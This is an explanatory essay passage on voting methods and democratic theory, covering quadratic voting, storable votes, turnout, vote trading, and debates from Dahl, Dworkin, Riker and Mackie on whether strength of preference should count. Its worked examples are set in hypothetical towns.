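Suppose everyone has 100 credits to divide between the playground vote and a second issue on which the same two groups disagree. The second issue is worth 1 point to everybody. The X supporters care equally about both issues, so they spend 50 credits on each and get about 7.1 votes on each. The parents care three times as much about the playground as about the second issue, so they spend 90 credits on the playground and 10 on the second issue, which buys about 9.5 and 3.2 votes. This assumes that voters think each vote is equally likely to matter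 on either issue. Y wins the playground vote by 427 to 389, and the majority wins the second issue. On each issue, the side with the larger total gain wins.

Now suppose that the second issue is also worth 3 points to each parent. The parents then split their credits equally, as the X supporters do, and lose both votes by 318 to 389, even though on each issue they stood to gain 135 points in total and the majority only 55. With equal budgets, votes show only how strongly a person feels about one issue compared with the others on the ballot. Someone who cares more about every issue looks the same as someone who cares less, as happens when a voting rule stretches every voter's scale to the same length. Adding more issues helps if it makes people's total stakes more equal.

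Casella and Macé note that nobody has rigorously worked out how voters would behave in equilibrium when they divide credits among several issues. Voters can also collude. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) describes three voters who each have three credits and care about a different proposal. If each voter spends all three credits on their own proposal, each proposal gets about 1.7 votes. If they agree to each spend one credit on every proposal, each proposal gets three votes.

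### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler method in 2005. Under storable votes, people who face several yes-or-no decisions get a fixed number of votes and may cast more than one on the same decision. Each extra vote on a decision uses up no more of the supply than the first, so voters in a large electorate usually do best by putting all their movable votes on the decision they care about most. Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman therefore suggested giving everyone an ordinary vote on each decision and a single bonus vote to use on any of them.

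If the 45 parents use their bonus votes on the playground, Y gets 90 votes. X gets 55 plus one for each supporter who also uses a bonus vote there, so Y wins if fewer than 35 do and ties if exactly 35 do. The minority is therefore most likely to win when it cares intensely about an issue and most of the majority cares more about something else. But because everyone has the same bonus vote, the method, like equal credits, doesn't account for some voters having more at stake overall. If the playground is the most important issue for everyone, X wins by 110 to 90, even though the parents have more at stake.

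Casella and Gelman proved that the bonus vote raises expected welfare in large electorates under certain conditions. Voters' preferences must be independent of one another and across issues. It must be uncertain in advance which side will have the majority on each issue, with both sides equally likely to have it, and the strength of preferences must follow the same pattern on both sides and on every issue. Compared with deciding each issue by a coin toss, the improvement under storable votes divided by the improvement under majority rule is

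(k × m + B × h) / (m × (k + B))

Here k is the number of issues, B is the weight of the bonus vote relative to an ordinary vote, m is voters' average gain from winning an issue, and h is their average gain from winning the issue that matters most to each of them. The ratio is above 1 because h is larger than m. For example, with four issues, a bonus vote that counts as one ordinary vote, and gains spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5, h is 0.8, and the improvement is 12 percent larger than under majority rule.

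These conditions don't cover a permanent minority, which knows in advance that it will be outnumbered on every issue. But Casella and Macé report that storable votes may suit such a group particularly well, because they give it a chance of winning occasionally. The majority can't defend every issue equally well if it doesn't know where the minority will concentrate its votes.

Working out the best strategy can be hard, especially when the decisions come one after another. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested storable votes in the laboratory and found that participants did not follow the equilibrium strategies. But participants cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, which was enough to bring total welfare very close to the theoretical prediction.

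### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) used real political issues, whereas researchers in a laboratory choose the participants' stakes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state's November ballot. These concerned bilingual teaching in public schools, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and a public vote on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance.

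After discarding incomplete or careless answers, Casella and Sanchez kept responses from 306 people who received one bonus vote and 313 who used a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or a single vote worth 2, with at most one vote per proposition. Voting on fewer propositions therefore reduced a person's total voting weight, as concentrating votes does in full quadratic voting. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any proposition that passed.

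Both methods produced the same four results as majority rule. The immigration measure was the closest, failing by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To learn what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group's members. They measured welfare as the total points of everyone on the winning side, scaled so that a coin toss scores 0 percent and always choosing the side with more points scores 100 percent.

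When the simulated voters cast the same votes as the real people, storable votes captured 29 percent of the welfare that majority rule had failed to capture, and quadratic voting captured 64 percent. Because the two groups differed by chance, Casella and Sanchez also combined them and simulated both methods on the same people, using three models of how people vote. The averages were:

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
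|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare score | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | | 18% | 34% |
| Of these, simulations in which total welfare fell | | 14% | 13% |

The differences in the welfare score were not statistically significant. The benefits also looked less certain when the simulations used people's actual votes. Among those simulations with a minority victory, welfare was lower than under majority rule in 28 percent of cases under storable votes and 36 percent under quadratic voting. Many people also concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent chose the single heavy vote, but it would have been best for only 24 percent, according to their own points.

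The welfare measure gives everyone 100 points, so, like equal credits, it doesn't capture whether some people have more at stake overall. The study therefore shows that both methods can use people's priorities, but not whether they would give the right weight to a group that cares more overall. Majority rule also already performed well, and Casella and Macé ask whether gains of this size would justify giving up a method that voters understand and accept.

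### Do quadratic ballots measure strength better?

Survey researchers have the same problem as election officials, since people can say they care strongly about everything. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) compared three ways of asking 3,551 American adults about ten policies. One group said whether they favored or opposed each policy a great deal, moderately or a little. A second group also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, and the votes a person cast on a policy cost the square of their number in credits.

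To check these answers against behavior, the researchers told participants that they might win $100 and could promise part of it to a group campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 people took part in a second round. They could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could change how much they would give to a stranger after learning that person's politics.

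In the second round, the gap in behavior between people at opposite ends of the scale was at least twice as large with the quadratic ballot as with plain ratings on all four measures. Adding the question about importance increased the gap by half at most, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The quadratic ballot also separated people whom ratings grouped together. Nearly everyone strongly favored equal pay for women and men in ratings, but when people had to spend credits, those who bought more votes for it were more likely to be women.

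A larger gap between the ends of a scale doesn't necessarily make the scale a better predictor. Few people spent most of their credits on one issue, so those at the ends of the quadratic scale were an unusually committed group. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates became noisier as the gap grew, so the signal-to-noise ratio stayed about the same. The quadratic ballot also had a dropout rate of 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for the others.

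The study can't show whether the quadratic rule matters or whether any fixed budget of credits would have worked as well. It also doesn't settle how to compare strength of preference between people, because two participants who each spend nine credits on gun control may not care about it equally. The answers didn't affect any decision, so participants had no reason to hide their views or plan around how others would vote. Quadratic ballots may therefore be useful in surveys even if they aren't a good way to run an election.

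### Turnout

Ordinary elections already require people to give up time to get to the polls. Suppose the town's voters value that time at anything from nothing to $10, with every amount equally common, and each voter thinks there is a 1 percent chance that their vote will decide the result. An X supporter, with $100 at stake, votes if they value the time at less than $1, so 10 percent of them turn out. A Y supporter, with $300 at stake, votes if they value it at less than $3, so 30 percent turn out. On average, Y gets 13.5 votes and X gets 5.5, although every ballot counts equally.

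Krishna and Morgan (2012) proved in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* that this works in general. An extra vote is more likely to decide the election if it goes to the side that is behind. That gives the side with less at stake more reason to turn out, but it can't put that side ahead. If X were expected to lead, a vote for Y would be more likely to matter than a vote for X, so the parents would turn out at more than three times the X supporters' rate. Y would then be ahead, which contradicts the assumption. As the electorate grows, the probability that the side with the larger total gain wins approaches 1. Even 10 percent of the voters can defeat the other 90 percent if each has more than nine times as much at stake.

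Only simple majority rule has this property. If Y needed two-thirds of the votes, it would win a large election only if its supporters' total gain were more than four times as large as the other side's. With 135 points against 55, Y would lose. The two-thirds rule itself favors X, and it also makes an X vote more likely to change the result, so X supporters have more reason to turn out.

The crucial assumption is that the cost of voting is unrelated to what voters want. Suppose the parents have to find a babysitter or lose pay to vote, so their costs range up to $30 instead of $10. Their turnout then falls to 10 percent, and X leads by 5.5 votes to 4.5 on average. X takes the lead once the parents' costs exceed about 2.45 times everyone else's, the same ratio as for wealth under quadratic voting. If voting is harder for poor people, their low turnout may look like indifference when it reflects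 long lines or inflexible jobs. In the published version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan (2015) identify further conditions on stakes, costs and the size of the electorate, and show that the side with the smaller total gain can win when these conditions fail.

Many people also vote out of duty or habit. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the share of people who vote approaches zero in very large elections, because one vote is so unlikely to matter. Casella and Macé report that such models help predict what makes turnout rise or fall but are much worse at explaining why so many people vote. If most voters would turn out whatever was at stake, turnout is a weaker sign of how strongly they feel. Under compulsory voting, turnout no longer reflects strength of preference at all, and X wins by 55 to 45.

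### Trading votes with other people

Legislators often support each other's bills, and many scholars have hoped that such trades would give weight to the strong preferences of minorities. William Riker and the political scientist Steven Brams published a counterexample in 1973, which Casella and Macé reproduce. Three legislators vote on six proposals, and without trading, all six pass and everyone gains 2 points. Each pair of legislators can then make a deal that defeats two proposals. Each of the two votes against a proposal that would give them 2 points, and in return the other votes against one that would take 4 points from them. Both gain 2 points, but the third legislator loses 6. After every pair has made one deal, all six proposals have failed and everyone has 0 points.

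Selling votes for money can have a similar problem, with no price that balances supply and demand. Suppose a proposal would gain Ann $12 and Alex $10 but cost Bob $30, and Bob needs one more vote to block it. Below $10, nobody sells. Above $10, Alex would sell, and Ann would then be glad to sell at any price because her vote would no longer matter, so more votes are for sale than Bob wants.

Economists have modeled such markets in other ways, with discouraging results. The people with the largest stakes tend to buy control of the whole decision, so everyone else's stakes hardly matter. In one model that Casella and Macé describe, stakes are distributed the same way on both sides, and a minority in a large electorate wins about half the time, whether it makes up 10 or 40 percent of the voters. They conclude that trading and selling votes are typically inefficient, and that methods in which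 people move their own votes between issues are more promising. Moving one's own votes can't take away someone else's influence in the same way, though it does affect who wins.

### One office and several candidates

Most of these methods were designed for choices between two options, but the town in earlier sections was electing one official from three candidates. Quadratic voting with money is the exception. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which people pay to support or oppose each of several alternatives. *A New Consensus Protocol*, by the same researchers, proves that the alternative with the highest total value wins and that the vote totals rank the others correctly. In theory, B would win in the town with set I's utilities and A would win in the cemetery town. But the result applies to voters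 who know one another's preferences, and the method still favors people with more money. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) analyzes a version that uses the vote totals as weights in a lottery, so the best candidate might not win.

Equal credits and storable votes work only if voters give up influence over one decision to gain it over another. In a single race between A and B, everyone would spend all their credits on that race, and the majority's favorite would win. With three candidates, voters could divide their credits among them, which would show how much a religious voter prefers A to B compared with B to C. But this would not show that the secular voters in the cemetery town hardly care about the whole election, since they would have nothing else to spend their credits on. If the town elected several officials on the same day, a bonus vote could help the religious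 families win the cemetery post, but the theorems about storable votes cover only two-candidate races.

Krishna and Morgan's theorem also covers only two candidates. If just A and B ran in the cemetery town, the religious families would have far more at stake than the secular voters, so they should turn out at a higher rate and elect A. With three candidates, turnout does nothing to prevent vote splitting. The town could hold a first round to narrow the field to two, but that round might eliminate the best candidate.

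## Whether strength of preference should count

If the town could measure everyone's strength of preference on a common scale, it would still have to decide whether a few strong preferences should outweigh many weak ones. On a question with two answers, each side's total is its number of supporters multiplied by their average stake. Counting heads and adding strengths therefore agree whenever the two sides care equally on average, even if stakes vary widely within each side. For a minority of 45 percent to have the larger total, its members must care more than 55/45, or 1.22, times as much as the majority. Smaller minorities must care much more:

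| Size of the minority | 49% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its average stake must exceed the majority's by a factor of | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |

In the cemetery town, the 40 religious voters each have 9 points at stake in the choice between A and B, while the 60 secular voters have about 1.6 on average. The ratio is 5.7, above the 1.5 that the religious voters need to outweigh the secular voters. In set I, the religious voters each have only 2 points at stake, while the secular voters have 9.6 on average.

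When a vote is nearly tied, a slight difference in average strength of preference can reverse the result, so the town would need to measure strength very accurately to know which side should win. But a mistake would do little harm, because the two sides' totals would be close. If 49 voters care 1.05 times as much as the other 51, the totals are 51.45 and 51. The hard cases are those in which the minority cares much more than the majority.

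### Dahl's mild majority

Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) examined cases in which a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a large minority strongly prefers another. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his remark that people who accept majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in such cases. Dahl wrote that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation."

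According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, an anonymous set of study notes on the book, Dahl thought that some distributions of opinion are compatible with democracy and others are not. These invented figures for 100 voters show the main cases:

| | Strongly for | Mildly for | Mildly against | Strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people near the middle | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Two committed camps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
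| Committed minority, mild majority | 45 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

Whether a country counts heads or adds up strengths of preference matters only when a committed minority faces a mild majority. When most people are near the middle, a majority can accept whatever policy wins. When two committed camps of equal size face each other, as in the American Civil War, both methods produce a tie, and half the country will find any decision unbearable.

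Dahl rejected many Americans' belief that their constitution protected minorities with strong preferences, and concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". The Senate gives every state two seats regardless of how strongly its people feel about a bill, and a court that strikes down a law doesn't measure how much each side cares. Storable votes, which let voters save votes for the decisions they care about most, weaken Dahl's conclusion, though they can't show whether one group has more at stake overall than another.

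Dahl thought that the real protection for American minorities was a consensus on basic values, which removes the most threatening options before anyone votes. This may explain why most political disputes stay mild. But the consensus offers little to a minority it leaves out, and when Dahl's book appeared, most Black adults in the South were still not registered to vote.

Strong preferences also affect politics between elections. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) describes Dahl's view that elections don't produce majority rule but do force leaders to consider the wishes of many minorities. Dahl thought any active and legitimate group in the United States had a good chance of making itself heard at some stage. He also thought differences in strength of preference helped democracy, because its committed supporters, though a minority, cared more than the many citizens with authoritarian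 leanings, who mostly stayed out of politics. Critics answered that Dahl was making excuses for rule by an elite over an apathetic public.

Politicians have a reason to respond to strength of preference even when they need a majority. In *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review*, Hill states this as the argument of his 2022 book, *Frustrated Majorities*. A review of the book gives gun control and abortion as issues on which popular majorities lose to more committed minorities. Suppose 20 of the 45 voters in a minority will choose a candidate on one issue alone, but only five of the 55 in the majority will. A candidate who sides with the minority gains 20 votes and loses five. This rewards people for voting on a single issue, which is only a rough sign of how much they have at stake. Someone with a great deal at stake on several issues can't vote on each of them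 alone.

### Kendall and Carey's dinner party

Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend the rest of an evening. Mr. and Mrs. Jones and Mrs. Smith have mild preferences among bridge, a movie, music and conversation. Mr. Smith is tired, has been listening to music all afternoon, and very much wants them to just sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would find it fairer, and more likely to keep the peace, to let Mr. Smith have his way even if the other three all wanted to play bridge.

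Kendall and Carey reject the idea that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule when a minority cares more, and appeals instead to stability. Their own concern is cooperation, because a government that ignores strong feelings becomes unstable and loses help it needs to achieve its aims. Each group must therefore be able to anticipate how the others will react. Kendall and Carey think ordinary voters can't do this, since elections don't even reveal the voters' own real preferences. They quote James Burnham's description of members of Congress who learn to feel the public's competing needs through letters, lunches and conversations with one another.

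The dinner party is an easy case because the guests know Mr. Smith, can see that he is tired, and will want to meet again. If he said he was exhausted every week, they might start to doubt him. Voters in a national election are mostly strangers, so they have more reason to suspect each other of exaggerating their scores.

Kendall and Carey's standard also gives little help in deciding who should win, because a country can predict who will resist a policy and still count the wrong people's interests. They suggest that the American system probably deserves an A+ for the years before the Civil War, since it gave each side fair warning of what the other would do. In 1850 Senator John C. Calhoun correctly warned the Senate that the agitation over slavery would end in disunion. But his warning concerned the strong preferences of slaveholders and their opponents. The enslaved people, who had the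 most at stake, had no vote and no senator to speak for them.

### Equal interests or equal votes

George Carey developed the case against simple head counts further after Kendall's death. In *Majority Rule Revisited*, Carey (1972) imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft in the Atlantic who have food and water for five days and must sail either north or south. Majority rule seems right only after Carey has assumed that all five are the same age, know the same facts, and can't bribe or trick one another. He thinks these assumptions all serve to make the decision affect everyone equally. Real policies affect people unequally, which Carey calls the law of differential impact. He concludes that majority rule outside such imaginary cases can violate the principles that make it attractive on the raft.

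This condition is stricter than necessary, by the arithmetic above. Majority rule gives the higher total as long as the two sides have the same average stake, even if individuals' stakes differ. Carey anticipates this answer and objects that it gratuitously assumes the differences will cancel out.

The best argument for counting strength of preference is that it treats everyone's interests as equally important. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained its appeal in a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books. If a community has too little medicine for everyone who is ill, it should treat the sickest first, and doing so doesn't imply that they are better people. If it can afford either a swimming pool or a theater and more people want the pool, it should build the pool unless the theatergoers care enough to outweigh the swimmers' greater numbers. Each person's share then depends on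 how much it matters to them and to others, and officials can't favor the people they admire.

Counting strength can also protect a minority from losing everything, like the 45 voters in the earlier example who lose ten questions in a row. But this protection is unreliable, because a group that makes up a tenth of the population must care more than nine times as much per person as everyone else to win. If the majority also feels strongly, that may be impossible on any realistic scale.

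One argument against counting strength of preference is that an equal vote expresses a citizen's equal standing. *Five to Four* (2014), an article on why courts decide by majority, lists respect for political equality as one of the three usual defenses of majority decisions, along with efficiency and the hope of reaching the best answer. Dahl himself came to rely on political equality, and Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes his later view that majority rule "is justified only as a means of achieving political equality". Henry Mayo, a political theorist whom Kendall and Carey quote, granted that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority to overrule almost as many passionate dissenters. But he called the example artificial and thought such cases would hardly arise except with alienated or permanent minorities, for whom the question matters most.

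The argument from equal standing is strong against a system that gives one citizen nine votes and another citizen one because an official has measured how strongly each of them feels. It is much weaker against storable votes or equal budgets of credits, which give everyone the same resources.

Critics also worry that counting strength of preference would reward fanaticism. John Harsanyi, whose theorem about total utility appeared earlier, argued that society should give higher priority to intensely felt desires and that people show their intensity by the risks they take. His example is someone who risks death to escape from a despotic government that has denied them a university education. Most people would agree that this person has a strong claim. But someone who would risk death to stop a neighbor from blaspheming also shows an intense desire by that measure. If the neighbor would readily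 give up blaspheming, adding up strengths favors the zealot. Counting strength also gives political and religious leaders a reason to keep their followers angry.

### A ban for everyone or freedom for the bloc

Suppose a town has 45 religious voters and 55 others. The religious bloc wants to ban Sunday football for everyone, and it also wants permission to hold its own processions through the streets. Each religious voter would gain 3 points from either measure, and each of the others would lose 1. Majority rule rejects both measures by 55 votes to 45, while total utility supports both by 135 points to 55. Neither method distinguishes between the two, although many people would think it much more reasonable to allow the processions than to ban the football.

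Dworkin drew a distinction that can separate them. A personal preference is about what one gets or does oneself, and an external preference is about what other people get or do. He argued that officials who add up preferences should leave out the external ones. Suppose that only half a point of each religious voter's gain from the football ban comes from having a quieter Sunday, and the rest comes from disapproval of the players. Suppose also that the processions cost each of the others 0.2 points in blocked streets and 0.8 in dislike of seeing the religion in public. The results are then:

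| | Votes for and against | All preferences | Personal preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Sunday football | 45 to 55 | 135 to 55 | 22.5 to 55 |
| Allow processions | 45 to 55 | 135 to 55 | 135 to 11 |

Leaving out external preferences defeats the ban and strengthens the case for the processions. It also protects the bloc if its opponents become more hostile. If each of the 55 disliked the processions by 4 points instead of 1, the full total would be 220 to 135 against allowing them, so counting strength would give the majority another argument for suppressing a minority. But if the increase came entirely from hostility to the religion, the personal total would still be 135 to 11 in favor.

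Dworkin thought it plausible that most preferences in postwar Texas favored segregated law schools, even after allowing for how strongly Black citizens wanted integration. A utilitarian who counted every preference at its full strength might therefore have had to defend segregation. Dworkin wanted to exclude external preferences because they make a person's chances depend on how much others respect that person. If people who never swim want a pool because they admire athletes or think the theater immoral, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

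The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice, and that ignoring what people want for others fails to treat the people who hold those preferences as equals. Dworkin replied that preferences differ from votes. People who cast their only vote for someone else's benefit have none left for themselves, but when people want a pool for others, their wishes for themselves still count in full. Even if this isn't called double counting, Dworkin's main point stands that if everyone's interests matter equally, officials can't also give weight to the view that some people's interests matter less.

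The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* reports that critics doubt anyone can draw a clear line between personal and external preferences. A religious parent may want quiet Sundays so that the children grow up devout, which is partly a wish about the parent's own family life and partly a wish about the neighbors. Dworkin admitted that the two kinds can be inseparable, as when a white student wants white classmates because of contempt for Black people. He concluded that where prejudice is widespread, no utilitarian argument for putting its victims at a disadvantage can be fair. Winger, a lawyer who wrote to the magazine in response, objected that arguments for welfare programs and charity also depend on external preferences. Dworkin's essay contains a possible answer, since it allows arguments that don't depend on preferences at all. A town can help the poor because it is just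 to do so, even if most of its citizens would prefer not to.

Harsanyi would exclude much less. He left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. In his view, people with such feelings remain members of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality should not count. He noted that J. J. C. Smart, another utilitarian, disagreed. Harsanyi's rule would exclude hatred of the processions, but it might still count support for the football ban. Religious voters who sincerely believe that Sunday football endangers the players' souls are not malicious, and their concern for others may be very strong. Harsanyi also wanted to count only the preferences people would have with full information and careful reasoning, but to apply that here, the town would have to decide whether the religion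 is true.

In the cemetery town, the religious families' strong preferences still count under either test because they concern the families' own graves and ceremonies, so A would still have the highest total. If A also promised religious law in the schools, the families' enthusiasm for that promise would concern other people's children as well as their own.

### Rights instead of heavier votes

No ballot discussed so far records why a voter gives a candidate a high or low score, so a clerk can't remove external preferences from the count. A town can protect some interests in advance by making them rights. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, adapts an example in which a caterer will serve only one drink to five members of a business school and four theologians. The five prefer beer to coffee and win the vote, but the theologians are teetotal and will have nothing to drink. Dowding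 thinks most people's sympathy for the theologians has little to do with strength of preference. If the five were alcoholics who craved beer more strongly than the theologians disliked the result, people would probably still side with the theologians. He concludes that the liberal solution is to give the theologians special rights.

A right to hold processions would protect the religious bloc no matter how many people disliked the processions, but the bloc would have no right to stop other people's football. Such a right reflects the difference between the two demands better than any way of weighing votes. But someone must decide which interests deserve this protection, and people can disagree about that as fiercely as they did about the original demands. Courts often settle these disagreements by voting. *Five to Four* points out that the United States Supreme Court decides important questions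 about rights by bare majorities, so the judges face the same problem of how to count opposing views.

### Riker's attack on the popular will

A town might agree on which preferences to count and still doubt that together they express a collective will. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker attacked the belief that voting reveals a will of the people that governments have a duty to carry out. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, quotes his verdict that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

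Riker argues that different reasonable rules can elect different candidates from the same preferences. In the first town, plurality elects A and the Borda count elects B. To prove that either result is the true will of the people, someone would have to know that will independently of any rule. Dowding explains that this is impossible because any way of combining the voters' preferences is itself a rule.

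Riker also relied on majority cycles. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. A vote between x and y followed by a vote between the winner and z elects z. Starting with y and z elects x, and starting with z and x elects y. Voters can also misreport their preferences, so Riker thought that nobody could be sure whether a result reflected what people wanted or successful manipulation. Dowding stresses that "arbitrary" in this argument means that the result depends on the procedure as well as on the voters' preferences, not that it is random.

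The political theorist Gerry Mackie has given the fullest reply. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), he argues that cycles among ordinary voters are absent or trivial, that common voting rules tend to agree when applied to real preferences, and that Arrow's independence condition lacks a good justification. He also finds a fallacy in the argument about manipulation, because the fact that any one election might involve undetected manipulation doesn't imply that all of them might. Riker's followers claimed that politicians often manipulate the agenda, but according to Dowding, Mackie examined their dozen or so historical examples and disputed every one. Mackie also pointed out that a successful manipulator has to know what the voters want, which Riker said nobody could know.

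The surveys described earlier found almost no cycles in national elections, which supports Mackie's claim that cycles are rare. They are weaker evidence that common voting rules produce the same winner, because in about a fifth of the presidential elections, the candidate who would have beaten every rival head to head did not come first. Mackie's strongest argument is therefore that a consistent majority preference usually exists, but plurality voting may not elect the candidate the majority prefers.

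Some theorists have welcomed cycles. Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help keep a democracy stable, because today's losers can hope to win on the same issue later. Mackie replies that if any minority can win, extreme and unpopular ones can too, which would cause more discontent than it relieved. He adds that losers can join winning coalitions even without a cycle. Suppose five voters' positions are arranged like the dots on the five side of a die. The center voter can form six different majorities with two of the others, but each majority chooses the same central policy. The four outer voters take turns on the winning side, though they gain little from it.

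Even if Mackie is right about all this, the popular will he defends is defined by majorities and rankings. Riker's claim that reasonable rules can disagree doesn't require a cycle, and the cemetery town doesn't have one. Someone who thinks majorities should decide can answer that B beats both rivals head to head and is clearly what the people want. But A has much higher total utility than B, so someone who counts strength of preference will give a different answer.

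### A mandate or only a title

Winners often claim a mandate from voters, meaning an instruction to carry out their program. A title is only the legal right to hold the office. If candidate A wins the town's plurality election under rules that everyone knew in advance, A has a title. Voters who value equal standing have a reason to accept it, because the count gave each of them one vote, but they can still campaign to replace the plurality rule.

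If a mandate must come from a majority, A has none, since 60 of the 100 voters prefer either rival to A. Salvador Allende likewise had a title to the Chilean presidency once Congress had chosen him, but no such mandate. B could make a stronger claim than A, because majorities prefer B to each rival, but those voters may still dislike many of B's policies. Kendall and Carey note that Dahl knew well how hard it is to extract a mandate from an electorate, and they add that voters can't be expected to foresee how their instructions will affect other people's willingness to cooperate. In their view, a sensible winner would ask how strongly the losers object before acting, whatever the size of the victory.

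A utilitarian might defend A in the cemetery town as the best choice for the town's welfare. The ballots don't show this, so that defense would have to rely on what people know about the town. It would also apply only to the cemetery, because that is what the religious families feel strongly about, and would give A no authority to change the schools.

In Riker's view, nobody has a mandate, including B. He thinks elections matter because they let voters remove officials, which gives officials a reason to avoid oppression and corruption. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx 2021) quotes his description of this power as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". Mackie objected that officials have no reason to behave well if arbitrary results might remove them anyway. Dowding answers that the threat of removal works as long as good officials are more likely than bad ones to stay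 in office.

Plurality voting can weaken even this threat. If A governs badly and all 60 secular voters want A out, they can still split 35 to 25 between B and C at the next election, and A will stay in office with the same 40 votes.
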